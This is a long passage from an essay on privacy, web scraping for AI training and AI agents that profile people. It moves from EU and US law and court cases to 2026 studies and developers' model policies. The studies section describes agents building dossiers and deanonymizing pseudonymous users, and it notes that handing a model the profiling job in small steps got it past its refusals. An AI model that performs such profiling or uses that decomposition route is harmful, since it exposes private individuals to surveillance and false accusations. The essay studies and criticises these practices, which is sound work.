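This factor also limits the EDPB's main example of lawful training, in which a developer builds a text generator only from open sources where the people concerned "have manifestly made the content public". The developer also respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. The EDPB considers that the balancing test may generally be met here. But a crawler cannot easily identify who decided to publish a fact, and a training set limited to what people had manifestly made public themselves would exclude most journalism about identifiable people and be much smaller than a general crawl of the web.

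Most scrapers have no relationship with the people whose data they copy, which should count against the scrapers. But the draft answers this point with its general observation that people may know about reuse, so the relationship factor has little effect.

Finally, the company should consider whether the person is, for example, a child or a public figure. The draft does not explain the effect, but a minister can presumably expect more reuse of his public statements than a private citizen can. Daniel Osei, the nine-year-old in the school newsletter, has no expectations about crawlers, and his parents agreed only that the school could celebrate his race. The EDPB recommends excluding sites used mainly by minors, but that filter would probably miss a primary school's website because its readers are mostly adults.

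### Robots.txt as evidence

Robots.txt dates from 1994. The file cannot stop a crawler, but many crawlers still follow it. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog describe the system as oddly polite in *The Great Scrape* (2025).

The EDPB considers such a file relevant to people's expectations only if they know about it, and most people have never opened one. A CAPTCHA is better evidence of what users believe, because they may have had to solve one.

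The robots.txt file also records the publisher's wishes rather than those of the person whose data is scraped. The newspaper that reported Hallam's fine may block crawlers because it wants AI companies to pay. If it sells a licence next year and removes the block, Hallam's expectations will not have changed. A small local paper may have no robots.txt file because nobody there has thought about it.

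The lack of a rule against AI crawlers in an older robots.txt file shows even less about the site owner's wishes. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, several months after releasing GPT-4. Until then, a site owner who allowed search engines could not block that crawler by name.

Robots.txt has a second function in the EDPB's guidance, which may protect people better. In 2024 the EDPB listed respecting these files among the extra safeguards that could help a company pass the balancing test. In the 2026 draft, excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping comes under data minimisation, the duty to collect only necessary data. A company gets no credit in the balancing test for doing what the law already requires. Users' beliefs about the file also matter less under this approach, since a developer who follows the advice will not scrape the site.

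### Notices and bans

The draft gives two examples of content-sharing platforms, one that warns its users about scraping and one that prohibits it, and they lead to opposite conclusions. The main difference between the examples is the platform's decision, since users of both may have posted similar holiday photographs for similar groups of friends.

This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's statement, just before its list of factors, that a company does not create a reasonable expectation simply by fulfilling its legal duty to inform people. The 2024 opinion applies the same caution to a line about AI in a privacy policy. The two positions are compatible if the first platform's warning does more than a routine notice. It reaches people before they upload anything, while they can still choose not to, and it comes from a service they use. The site is also open and does not ban scraping.

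However, the example does not require anyone to have read the warning. A message on the upload screen and a sentence deep in the terms of service could both count as communicating the possibility to users. On the descriptive reading that difference should be decisive. On the normative reading it also matters whether people had a real choice. A parent whose child's football club organises everything on one platform can't easily leave because of a sentence about scraping. (Companies that rely on expectations their own notices have created raise a more general problem.)

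People who posted online many years ago had the least reason to foresee AI training, and an exception to the duty to inform makes them the least likely to hear about it. A company need not contact people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB gives the example of a developer that collects posts up to 20 years old from a very large number of people. That developer may instead publish a notice on its own website, along with other safeguards. But a developer that collects recent posts from 5,000 identifiable members of a closed group has to tell each of them.

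The board admits that even people who know about scraping find it difficult to protect their data from it, so hearing about it might not help them much. If they expect a use of their data because they cannot prevent it, they have not accepted that use.

### Meta's users in Cologne

The Cologne court had to apply these ideas when the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked it to stop Meta from training AI on public posts, photographs and comments from adults' accounts. On 10 June 2024 Meta had announced that it would begin training on European users' public posts on 26 June, but it postponed the plan after regulators and others objected. In April 2025 it announced a new start date of 27 May and gave users about six weeks to object.

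The court refused on 23 May 2025. It mainly considered the consequences for the people affected and whether they had to expect such use when Meta collected the data. For expectations, it set a cutoff of 26 June 2024. Anyone who posted publicly after that date could expect AI training, because Meta's intention was clear even though it had postponed the plan. The judges could not find such an expectation for earlier posts. Much of the public had long been unfamiliar with AI training. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people might have expected scraping of the open web, but Meta's own terms offered protection against scraping. Hamburg's data protection commissioner said at the hearing that the cutoff should be 27 May 2025.

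Meta also submitted press releases from large AI companies to show that scraping for training was common. The judges gave this no weight because they held that an industry's habits, which may themselves be abusive, do not shape what people can legitimately expect. This reasoning is normative, though the judgment otherwise relies heavily on what users could have known.

Yet Meta could use the older posts too. The court reasoned that users could make their posts private or object, and that Meta's interest was very weighty, partly because the EU wants to become a leader in trustworthy AI. The data were already visible to everyone and findable through search engines, and Meta had removed some identifying details. So Meta could use the older posts even without an expectation that it would, although such an expectation helped justify using the newer ones.

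People who appear in someone else's post fared worst. Only the account holder could object, and schools, nurseries and companies could not do so even for their own accounts. If Daniel's school put his race on its public Facebook page, neither he nor his parents could use Meta's form to keep it out of the training data. The judges acknowledged this gap, with photographs of children in mind, but still allowed the use because they considered the intrusion fairly slight, given Meta's precautions. They thought a fact that appears only once in a vast dataset would probably not reappear intact in a model's answers.

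This decision gives only limited support to companies that scrape other people's websites. Meta had a direct relationship with its users, could email them and offered them a form. The court remarked that web scraping would be considerably more intrusive because Meta's safeguards would not work there. It also considered only the training and left harm from the model's later answers to separate proceedings. The court decided after a summary examination in an urgent procedure. Its decision is final, but heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still pursue the dispute in main proceedings.

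The ruling also shows that it is unclear which date matters for scraped data. The GDPR's preamble refers to what people can expect when their data are collected. Meta collected a post when the user uploaded it, but a scraper may collect a post from 2010 in 2026. If the scraping date counts, a use that nobody could have foreseen in 2010 becomes expected simply because the company collected the post later.

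### Clearview's photographs

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other sites, and built a tool that uses a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Its main customers were police forces. The people in the photographs often knew that anyone could see the images, so the company could make a strong version of the usual argument that people cannot reasonably expect privacy for public information.

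Regulators rejected Clearview's use of online photographs for facial recognition. In February 2021 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that the company had needed consent. They held that an exemption for publicly available information did not cover social media pictures that a company reused for an unrelated purpose. Later that year the French regulator, CNIL, relied directly on expectations, reasoning that people whose photographs are accessible online do not reasonably expect a company to put those photographs into a facial recognition system that states could use for policing. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed that European law applied to it.

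CNIL described the use much more specifically than "others may reuse what I post", and few people in 2021 could have foreseen it in that detail. But Clearview has since become famous, and someone who uploads a portrait today may well suspect that a facial recognition company will copy it. It would be strange if that publicity made Clearview's conduct acceptable. CNIL's finding is easier to defend on the normative reading, under which people are entitled to show their faces to friends, or to the public, without being kept permanently in a facial recognition database.

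Alberta's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in the province and to delete those it held. The province's rules required consent to collect personal information but exempted information in a "publication" such as a magazine, book or newspaper, and the commissioner did not count social media as a publication. In 2025 Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench found that reading reasonable, but he ruled that the rules violated freedom of expression. With such a narrow exemption, ordinary search engines would also need consent to copy personal information from the web so that people can find things. He struck out the examples of publications, leaving a wider exemption for material that people have intentionally made public. Clearview gained little, because he also accepted the commissioner's separate finding that the company had no reasonable purpose for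 its collection.

The judgment distinguishes whether data is public from whether a particular use of it is allowed, a distinction the phrase "publicly available" tends to blur. A search engine may be allowed to index a public photograph even if a company is not allowed to add it to a biometric database. The two uses differ in purpose, so a rule that considers only the source of the data cannot distinguish them.

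The EU's AI Act also regulates scraping by its purpose, but without a balancing test. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The ban applies even if people posted the pictures themselves or expected the scraping. According to the European Commission's guidance, it does not cover scraping faces to train a system that generates fictitious people, because that system does not recognise anyone. The developer must still comply with the GDPR. The ban gives companies certainty, and regulators do not have to investigate what millions of people believed. It works because lawmakers could define the harmful use narrowly in advance, which they cannot do for a general-purpose language model.

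### Scraping in the United States

American disputes about scraping have mostly concerned the scraper and the website. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn told the analytics company hiQ to stop copying its members' public profiles, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. LinkedIn argued that it was protecting its members. More than 50 million of them had used a setting that stopped the site from announcing changes to their profiles, perhaps so that employers would not notice a job search. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought these members might want to spare their contacts too many notifications. It also noted that LinkedIn sold recruiters a product that alerted them to profile changes.

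In hiQ v. LinkedIn, an appeals court held in 2019 and again in 2022 that a federal anti-hacking law probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. The court was deciding only whether hiQ should keep its access while the case continued, so people overstate the ruling when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that scraping public pages is legal. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping. The members whose job histories hiQ scraped were not parties to the case.

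State privacy laws often exclude public information, so no balancing test applies to it. California's main privacy statute does not treat information as personal if it comes lawfully from government records, or if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it available to the general public. If Hallam lived in Sacramento, her house price and the newspaper report would probably both fall outside the law, and a developer would not need to consider what she expected. One part of the exemption still gives expectations some weight, because it does not apply to information that someone passed on if the person described had restricted it to a specific audience.

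Some state laws give faces more protection. California does not count biometric information as publicly available if a business collected it without the person's knowledge. Illinois requires written permission before a company collects a scan of someone's facial geometry. After the American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois law, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide.

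### The case against scraping and the case for it

Solove and Hartzog think the American exemptions and the scrapers' habits both rest on the mistake of treating publicly available data as if anyone may take it. They argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle in privacy law. The scraper gives no notice, often states no purpose, collects far more than it needs and offers people no way to see or correct what it holds. Scraping also undermines other companies' promises. A social network may tell its users that it vets everyone it shares data with, but the vetting is pointless if an unapproved company can copy the site.

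Solove and Hartzog do not want a general ban on scraping. Scraping makes the web searchable, and journalists and researchers use it to hold companies and governments to account. If every site blocked automated access, the web would break up into closed platforms. They would instead treat the scraping of personal data as a form of surveillance, require websites to defend against it as part of their duty to keep data secure, and make the public interest the main test of whether scraping is allowed.

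That proposal gives better results than expectations in some of the difficult cases. No parent foresaw that a researcher would count how often school newsletters praise girls and boys for sport, but the public benefits and nobody learns about Daniel. But Clearview's defenders could also claim a public interest, since police have used its tool to identify suspects. Someone would have to decide how much that interest counts, and the proposal moves the disagreement to that decision.

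Developers argue mainly from the scale of training. A language model learns grammar, facts and reasoning from enormous amounts of varied text, and the developer usually has no interest in any one person mentioned in it. Meta told the Cologne court that it needed local posts so that its assistant could adapt to regional customs, and the judges did not doubt that training required large quantities of data. Removing every personal detail would also make the model worse, because without reading about identifiable people it would know very little history or politics.

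OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tell site owners how to use robots.txt to exclude their pages from training, and Anthropic also undertakes not to bypass CAPTCHAs. These commitments are useful, but they give the choice to website owners. Hallam cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt file, and a developer that follows it will still collect the report if the newspaper permits crawling. The argument from scale is also stronger for learning language than for retaining facts about private individuals. A model can learn how newspapers report court cases without retaining the names of people fined for driving without insurance.

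### Should the law settle the balance in advance?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In return, people would have gained better information and an unconditional right to object (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). The member states resisted at first. By May 2026 their draft had moved most of the article to the non-binding preamble and dropped the unconditional right to object.

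The member states changed course on 21 October, when the Council, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that restores the rule as Article 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. The text is not yet law. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text.

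Critics object to the present arrangement for opposite reasons. Barczentewicz argues that the EDPB's 2024 opinion left the main questions open, giving regulators wide discretion and developers little certainty. He would have accepted the Commission's original bargain. Privacy campaigners object that companies can rely on legitimate interest at all. The Austrian group noyb argued in 2025 that Meta should have to ask its users first, because the EU's Court of Justice had already barred it from relying on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. In that 2023 judgment, the court also doubted whether "product improvement" could justify such extensive processing, partly because users could not reasonably expect it.

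In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". Its founder, Max Schrems, complains that people were told for decades that their data was safe and would at most be used for advertising, and that companies may now use the same data for AI. The group adds that the rule would also apply to people who have never been customers of an AI company. Schrems's complaint appeals to what people expected, and it is strongest for the old posts, for which the Cologne court found no expectation of such use.

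How much the new article would change depends on whether the ordinary balancing test still applies. noyb reads the article as presuming that a company's interest in AI overrides people's rights. If that is correct, expectations would lose most of their influence over training, and Hallam's best remaining protection would be a right to object to a company she has probably never heard of. But the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), and KIberblick regards the new article largely as confirming what developers already do. If that reference keeps the balancing test in place, a company would still have to consider what people could expect when it scraped their data.

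## What can AI agents now learn about a person from public sources?

When someone asks an AI agent to find out about Ruth Hallam, the agent can spend a long time researching her alone, whereas a company that trains a language model on the report of her fine usually has no interest in her. In 2026 three research teams measured how much such agents find, how often they make mistakes and what they cost.

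### Agents against investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on one person using only sources that anyone can query online. It starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. To compare the agent with professionals, the researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the volunteers lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

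The investigators spent about four hours on each case and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. It answered 78% correctly with an average budget of $70, and it solved 15 questions that none of the three investigators had answered correctly.

Seven people is a small sample, and Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case. He also reports that the agent's sources included commercial databases and services that search past data leaks. A leaked address that anyone may be able to buy is still not public information in the sense of something anyone can lawfully access. The results may therefore overstate what an agent could learn from open web pages and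 registers alone.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between an AI agent and less experienced people, three doctoral students in computer science. The agent received only the name and main affiliation of each of 30 researchers, who had been first authors at a computer science conference and had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were accurate. The students collected about 15 per person and made no mistakes, but they stopped after 18 minutes on average, so the difference in number probably reflects patience as well as skill.

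Academics are easy to profile because universities and publishers put so much about them online. The team chose them partly for that reason, as a worst case. It then repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked every item about themselves. This time the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, with 92% accuracy.

The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per academic, though the extra 11 minutes would deter few people.

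### Long dossiers and their mistakes

In a larger experiment, Paleka and colleagues produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Readers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, and 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all. These are guesses, presumably by people who have never worked as investigators, so the 30-hour estimate is weaker evidence than the direct comparison with investigators.

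Almost 97% of the readers found at least one mistake. When the researchers examined 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. Even at that low rate, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones. Some were harmless. In one case, the agent mistook a cat, whose family had made it a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. Another dossier falsely claimed that someone had exaggerated their achievements, an accusation the volunteer thought could end a career. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026) reported in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* that 13% of the false statements assessed could do serious harm.

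The volunteers could spot these mistakes because they knew their own lives. An employer reading the same 12,800 words could not, and the many accurate details would make the false ones more believable. Checking the sources would not always help, because in Chen and colleagues' test on 30 volunteers, only about 70% of the agent's links were accurate.

### Surprise at a fact and surprise at an inference

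The volunteers in the larger experiment knew that an agent would investigate them, yet the median reader found 11 findings surprising. Their comments suggest that they were surprised for different reasons.

Sometimes a volunteer had not realised that a fact was online. One dossier included the disappearance without trace of the volunteer's father from the family home. The volunteer called this "something most of my friends don't know about me" and did not know how the agent had found it. The dossier's wording resembles a missing-person notice, so somebody had probably published it.

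In other cases the agent reached conclusions that apparently no page stated. It pieced together the dates of one volunteer's relationships with a partner and an ex-partner, and found that the relationships overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the finding and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent also worked out another volunteer's home address from an abbreviation the family used online. That volunteer wrote, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet".

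Unexpected findings also came from the posts of relatives and acquaintances, which revealed things people had not shared themselves. One dossier identified a volunteer as a colonel's daughter, which she had not expected because "neither of us ever wrote this publicly". Her remark doesn't establish whether someone else had written it or the agent had inferred it.

The difference between the two surprises matters for any argument from expectations. A volunteer who did not know about a page was mistaken about what was on the web. They might have found the page by searching for their own name, and they can ask the publisher to remove it. A volunteer surprised by an inference may have known about every page the agent used and seen nothing to worry about in any of them. It is also hard for them to know what to delete, because the affair, like the anonymous forum writer's diagnosis, was inferred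 from public facts, in this case ordinary ones about two relationships.

Chen and colleagues sort findings more finely, into three tiers:

- **Stated** facts appear in so many words, such as an email address on a staff page.
- **Inferred** facts follow from a single source that does not state them. In one example, a blogger grumbles about a road junction and remembers a television series, and a model infers her city and approximate age.
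- **Aggregated** facts emerge only when someone combines several sources or posts. One volunteer had a public account about hobbies, and no single post on it was sensitive. From the pattern of cafés and restaurants in two cities, the agent deduced the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked.

The tiers rank facts by how much work it takes to discover them, not by how much harm they can do. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, a home address stated on one page is more dangerous than a profile of their taste in restaurants pieced together from many pages.

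### How invasive it feels

Chen and colleagues tested whether people react differently to the three tiers by giving 60 participants a set of scenarios and asking how severely each kind of finding would invade their privacy. Ratings rose from stated to inferred to aggregated facts in every scenario. But participants disagreed widely about whether investigating public information violates privacy at all, with some seeing no invasion and others a severe one. Many people seem to dislike what aggregation produces but to be unsure whether it is wrong to look.

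These ratings measure discomfort, and people can feel uncomfortable about something they fully expect. About half of the study's participants were academics, who are used to having more of their lives online than most people.

The team also analysed 2,159 comments on a post on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The post's writer complained that universities publish articles giving the full name, class, subject and photograph of students who win competitions. Anyone who knew a student's name and region could then find the article by searching WeChat, a messaging app. The writer had objected to appearing in such articles, without success. The case resembles that of Daniel Osei and his school's newsletter.

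A language model sorted the comments by theme, and two researchers checked its work on a tenth of them. Helplessness was the most prominent emotion. Commenters mostly held the schools and search platforms responsible, and consent was the safeguard they mentioned most. A few called the search tools convenient. People who comment on an alarming post are not a random sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the case is not statistically representative. The original complaint was also about a search by name and region, so it provides little evidence about what AI adds to the problem.

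The volunteers who read their own dossiers had a better basis for judging, and 27% of them thought the contents could do serious harm. ifanr reports that 42% wanted AI assistants to refuse profiling tasks in general, while 14% thought assistants should generally help. All of them had volunteered to be investigated, so the figures may leave out the people who care most about privacy.

### Naming the person behind a pseudonym

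A dossier normally starts from a name, but an AI system can sometimes start from anonymous posts and find the name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that correctly identified up to 68% of the identifiable people (recall), with 90% of its guesses correct (precision).

Suppose 20 people write on a forum under invented names, and all 20 also appear in a professional directory. An AI system names 10 of them, 9 correctly, and makes no guess about the rest. Its recall is 9 out of 20, or 45%, and its precision is 9 out of 10, or 90%. A system with a stricter threshold for naming someone would usually have higher precision and lower recall.

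The researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, to avoid exposing people who were actually trying to stay anonymous. A language model removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, and an agent then tried to re-identify each person. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly (67% recall at 90% precision), and abstained on nearly all the others. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

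A second experiment matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts without searching the web. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% with 89,000. An older statistical method achieved 0.1% recall on the larger set.

People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to stay anonymous, and they may write more freely about their jobs than someone who is. The system did much worse when it had less information. In a test on Reddit film discussions, it had to match what each user wrote in one group of forums with what the same user wrote in another. At 90% precision, its recall was only 8.5% overall, rising from 3% for users who had mentioned just one film in both groups to 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

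Most of the experiments also guaranteed that every person had a match among the candidates, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Suppose someone runs the system on 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people in the directory. It matches 50 of those 100 to the right person and five to the wrong one. If it also matches 1% of the other 9,900 to someone, that adds 99 mistakes. Only 50 of its 154 guesses are then right, so precision falls to 32%. The system can avoid this by guessing less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, it could still identify about 9% of the matching accounts at 90% precision.

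AI agents appear to have identified some people who were promised anonymity. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other occupations, and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so both results depend on the researchers' own checks. The gap between the results still suggests that scientists who describe published projects are easier to identify than most people, whose work leaves no such record.

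### Which requests the models refused

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often models declined to profile the 30 academics. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, GPT-4o 10% and DeepSeek V3 never. With search switched on, none of the five systems tested refused anyone. The models therefore refused more often when they had less information to reveal, although a model that declines without search may simply have no information about the person.

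Gemini's "deep research" mode, which carries out long searches by itself, was the exception and refused every request. But the same underlying model refused only 3% of the time inside the researchers' agent, which gave it the job in small pieces. Adding a general instruction to refuse tasks that invade privacy had almost no effect. The highest refusal rate at any stage was 7%, for GPT-4o.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date, but such misuse may remain hard to block. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking it because each step, such as summarising a page or ranking search results, looks like ordinary work. A model that receives only one step may be unable to detect that the step is part of compiling a dossier.

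### Clearview's prototype

In September 2026, WIRED reported that the company Clearview AI was testing an AI assistant called InquiryIQ. As Lacsina describes in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the assistant takes a possible match from Clearview's facial recognition search, searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, and organises the results for an investigator.

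Clearview says that InquiryIQ is still a prototype, that police do not yet have it and that a human would have to verify what it finds. The company also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators discovered something. That would be an advantage, since an officer may remember little of how they found something after browsing by hand. Critics worry that investigations would no longer take the time and effort they used to.

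Starting from a face also creates a risk that human checking may miss. If the facial match is wrong, the assistant could compile an accurate profile of an innocent person, and an officer who verified each address and employer would find them all correct. The officer would need to recheck the match itself, preferably before reading a profile that makes the person seem familiar.

### The price of profiling a town

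Practical obscurity depends on what an investigation costs, and the studies provide prices for estimating how far that cost has fallen. The table uses their prices per person to calculate the cost of investigating everyone in a town of 40,000. For the dossier compiled by hand, it uses the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours and the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour.

| Method | One person | The whole town |
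| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator answering set questions | $284 | $11.4 million |
| Agent with the same score | $16 | $640,000 |
| Full dossier compiled by hand | $2,160 | $86.4 million |
| Full dossier compiled by an agent | about $100 | about $4 million |
| Shorter profile by the agent of Chen and colleagues | under $3 | under $120,000 |

These rough figures assume that the average resident is as easy to investigate as a volunteer and that websites would allow so many searches. The shorter profile in the last row also contains much less than the full dossier, so their costs are not directly comparable.

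When someone is researching one person, the lower price matters most if their motive is weak. An insurer contesting a large claim, or a husband preparing for a bitter divorce, might have paid the earlier price of $2,160. Hallam's neighbour would not have spent that to satisfy his curiosity, but he might spend $3. Even before AI, practical obscurity gave little protection against a determined and wealthy opponent. It mainly protected people from the much larger group who were only slightly interested in them.

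The change is greater for a town. Compiling 40,000 dossiers by hand would take 1.2 million hours, or more than 600 years of full-time work for one investigator. Anyone planning it would need hundreds of staff, some of whom might object or talk to a reporter. Investigators therefore had to choose a target first, usually someone they had a reason to suspect or dislike. For $4 million, a government could profile everyone and choose its targets afterwards, by searching the dossiers for people who attended a protest or had an affair. A large company or a well-funded campaign group could afford a less detailed version for $120,000.

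People can try to make themselves more expensive to investigate, but the early results are discouraging. In a trial described by ifanr, one volunteer planted false details online, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The girlfriend added only about 5% to the cost of the investigation, and the agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be obscuring the truth on purpose.

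A cheap dossier will also probably have fewer people checking it. If mistakes were as common across the town as among the volunteers, about 38,800 of the 40,000 dossiers would contain at least one. Most residents would never see their own dossier.

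## How should an AI system answer questions about a private individual?

Many people who ask an AI system about someone want a single fact, such as a phone number or the street where a former colleague now lives. Developers have to decide in advance how their models should answer, and the largest companies have published some of their decisions. They base them on different grounds: what the person being asked about could expect, how much harm an answer might do, what the law allows, or a fixed list of details a model must not reveal.

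### OpenAI's rule and its examples

Under the "Protect people's privacy" rule in OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version), a model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. Context partly determines what counts as private or sensitive. For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It should also cite sources for personal data when it can.

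OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and this rule has the highest, "root". Users and companies that build products on the model can change many of the document's other instructions, but they cannot switch this one off. OpenAI had been similarly firm in February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* named both building a bomb and violating personal privacy as things a model should never give detailed instructions for.

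The rule mentions expectations only once, as the reason for withholding an official's personal telephone number. The standard for public figures is based partly on harm, and one of the examples rules out certain details in all circumstances. These grounds can lead to different answers. For example, Ruth Hallam could expect people in her town to read about her fine when the newspaper reported it, but an employer who learns of it today might still refuse to hire her.

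In its examples, OpenAI also treats unnecessary refusals as errors. One is refusing, on privacy grounds, to give a user in Toronto the mayor's telephone number and email address, which the mayor's office publishes. Another is refusing to list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details. Estate agents are private individuals, but they advertise those details so that strangers will call.

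In the Acme example, a user interested in a business partnership asks for information that includes even social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and a plan to scrape the information as errors. The model should decline to share home addresses and other private details, even if they have leaked online, and suggest another way to approach Acme.

In the last example, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of their names, class years and telephone numbers. The model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from having it rearranged, and that the model should assume the user has the right to share the file. So a model may format several hundred private telephone numbers, although it may not look up even one. This reasoning leaves out the former students' expectations. They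 may have expected classmates to use the directory to look up a friend, but a spreadsheet would make it easier to call everyone listed, for example to sell insurance.

Few of these examples are difficult. Nobody needs a credit card number to propose a partnership, so the Acme example gives little help when someone with an ordinary reason asks for one home address. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company often chooses examples close to an important boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI did this in its next revision. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) argues that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

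### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI's privacy rule was in a chapter called "Stay in bounds". The version of 29 October 2026 changed that heading to "Minimize harm", as a comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) shows. An earlier revision that August covered topics such as teenagers' relationships with chatbots, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no privacy changes for that revision.

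Privacy seems to have become more prominent among OpenAI's root-level rules. In 2025, the company described these rules as preventing catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine its order of authority. It did not mention privacy, although the privacy rule was at root level. Mowshowitz reports that the new description emphasises "exposing private personal information" and gives less emphasis to physical harm. He dislikes the change but considers the new document similar to the old one overall.

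The new heading also suggests that OpenAI now justifies the rule more by harm than by expectations. Newsroom America summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. That would help Hallam if an answer could lead a stranger to her home, but less so if she simply disliked a stranger reading about her, since the consequences of his reading are hard to foresee.

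OpenAI now instructs its models to follow social and professional norms because their work affects the people who appear in a task as well as the user. Those people would include Hallam. But this instruction is a default, so it has less authority than a root-level rule.

The revision loosened one protection for other people by letting users override OpenAI's instruction on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which OpenAI had previously set at root level. According to 日本時事新聞, the new text requires a model to have explicit and specific permission before it affects others more negatively than social norms allow. The user presumably gives that permission, even though the effect falls on someone else.

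A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec gives users more precise protection by covering how models use memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the section calls for "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's idea. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in an email it drafts to her colleagues. The model should not mention something "merely because it is available", and should consider whether it might be out of date or reach the wrong audience. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to a newspaper report about Hallam. She needs the protection more, because a user can correct the model or delete its memories, while Hallam does not know that the conversation is happening.

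### What other companies tell their models and users

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, lists privacy among the values that Claude should weigh against one another, along with access to information, rather than among its few absolute prohibitions. Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, and how much difference its help would make, which may be little if the information is already freely available. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

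OpenAI denies that online availability is enough to permit disclosure, while Anthropic counts it as one reason to help. The strength of that reason should depend on how much effort the user would need to find the information without the AI's help, which is small for the first search result and large for an address pieced together from forty pages.

Anthropic also has a usage policy that binds its customers. The version in force from September 2025 prohibits violating privacy law and collecting private information without permission, including "non-public contact details". This category is fixed, and a home address in an open land register may fall outside it.

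Google, Meta and xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, have also published usage policies for their models. In 2025, Google's policy prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited collecting or inferring private or sensitive information unless the user had a legal right to do so. xAI's policy prohibited users from breaking the law, including by violating a person's privacy.

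Rules based on law give Hallam little protection where the law exempts public information, as California's main privacy statute largely does. Rules based on consent protect people too much, because a reporter following a minister's property deals would have to stop if the minister objected.

### What the models do

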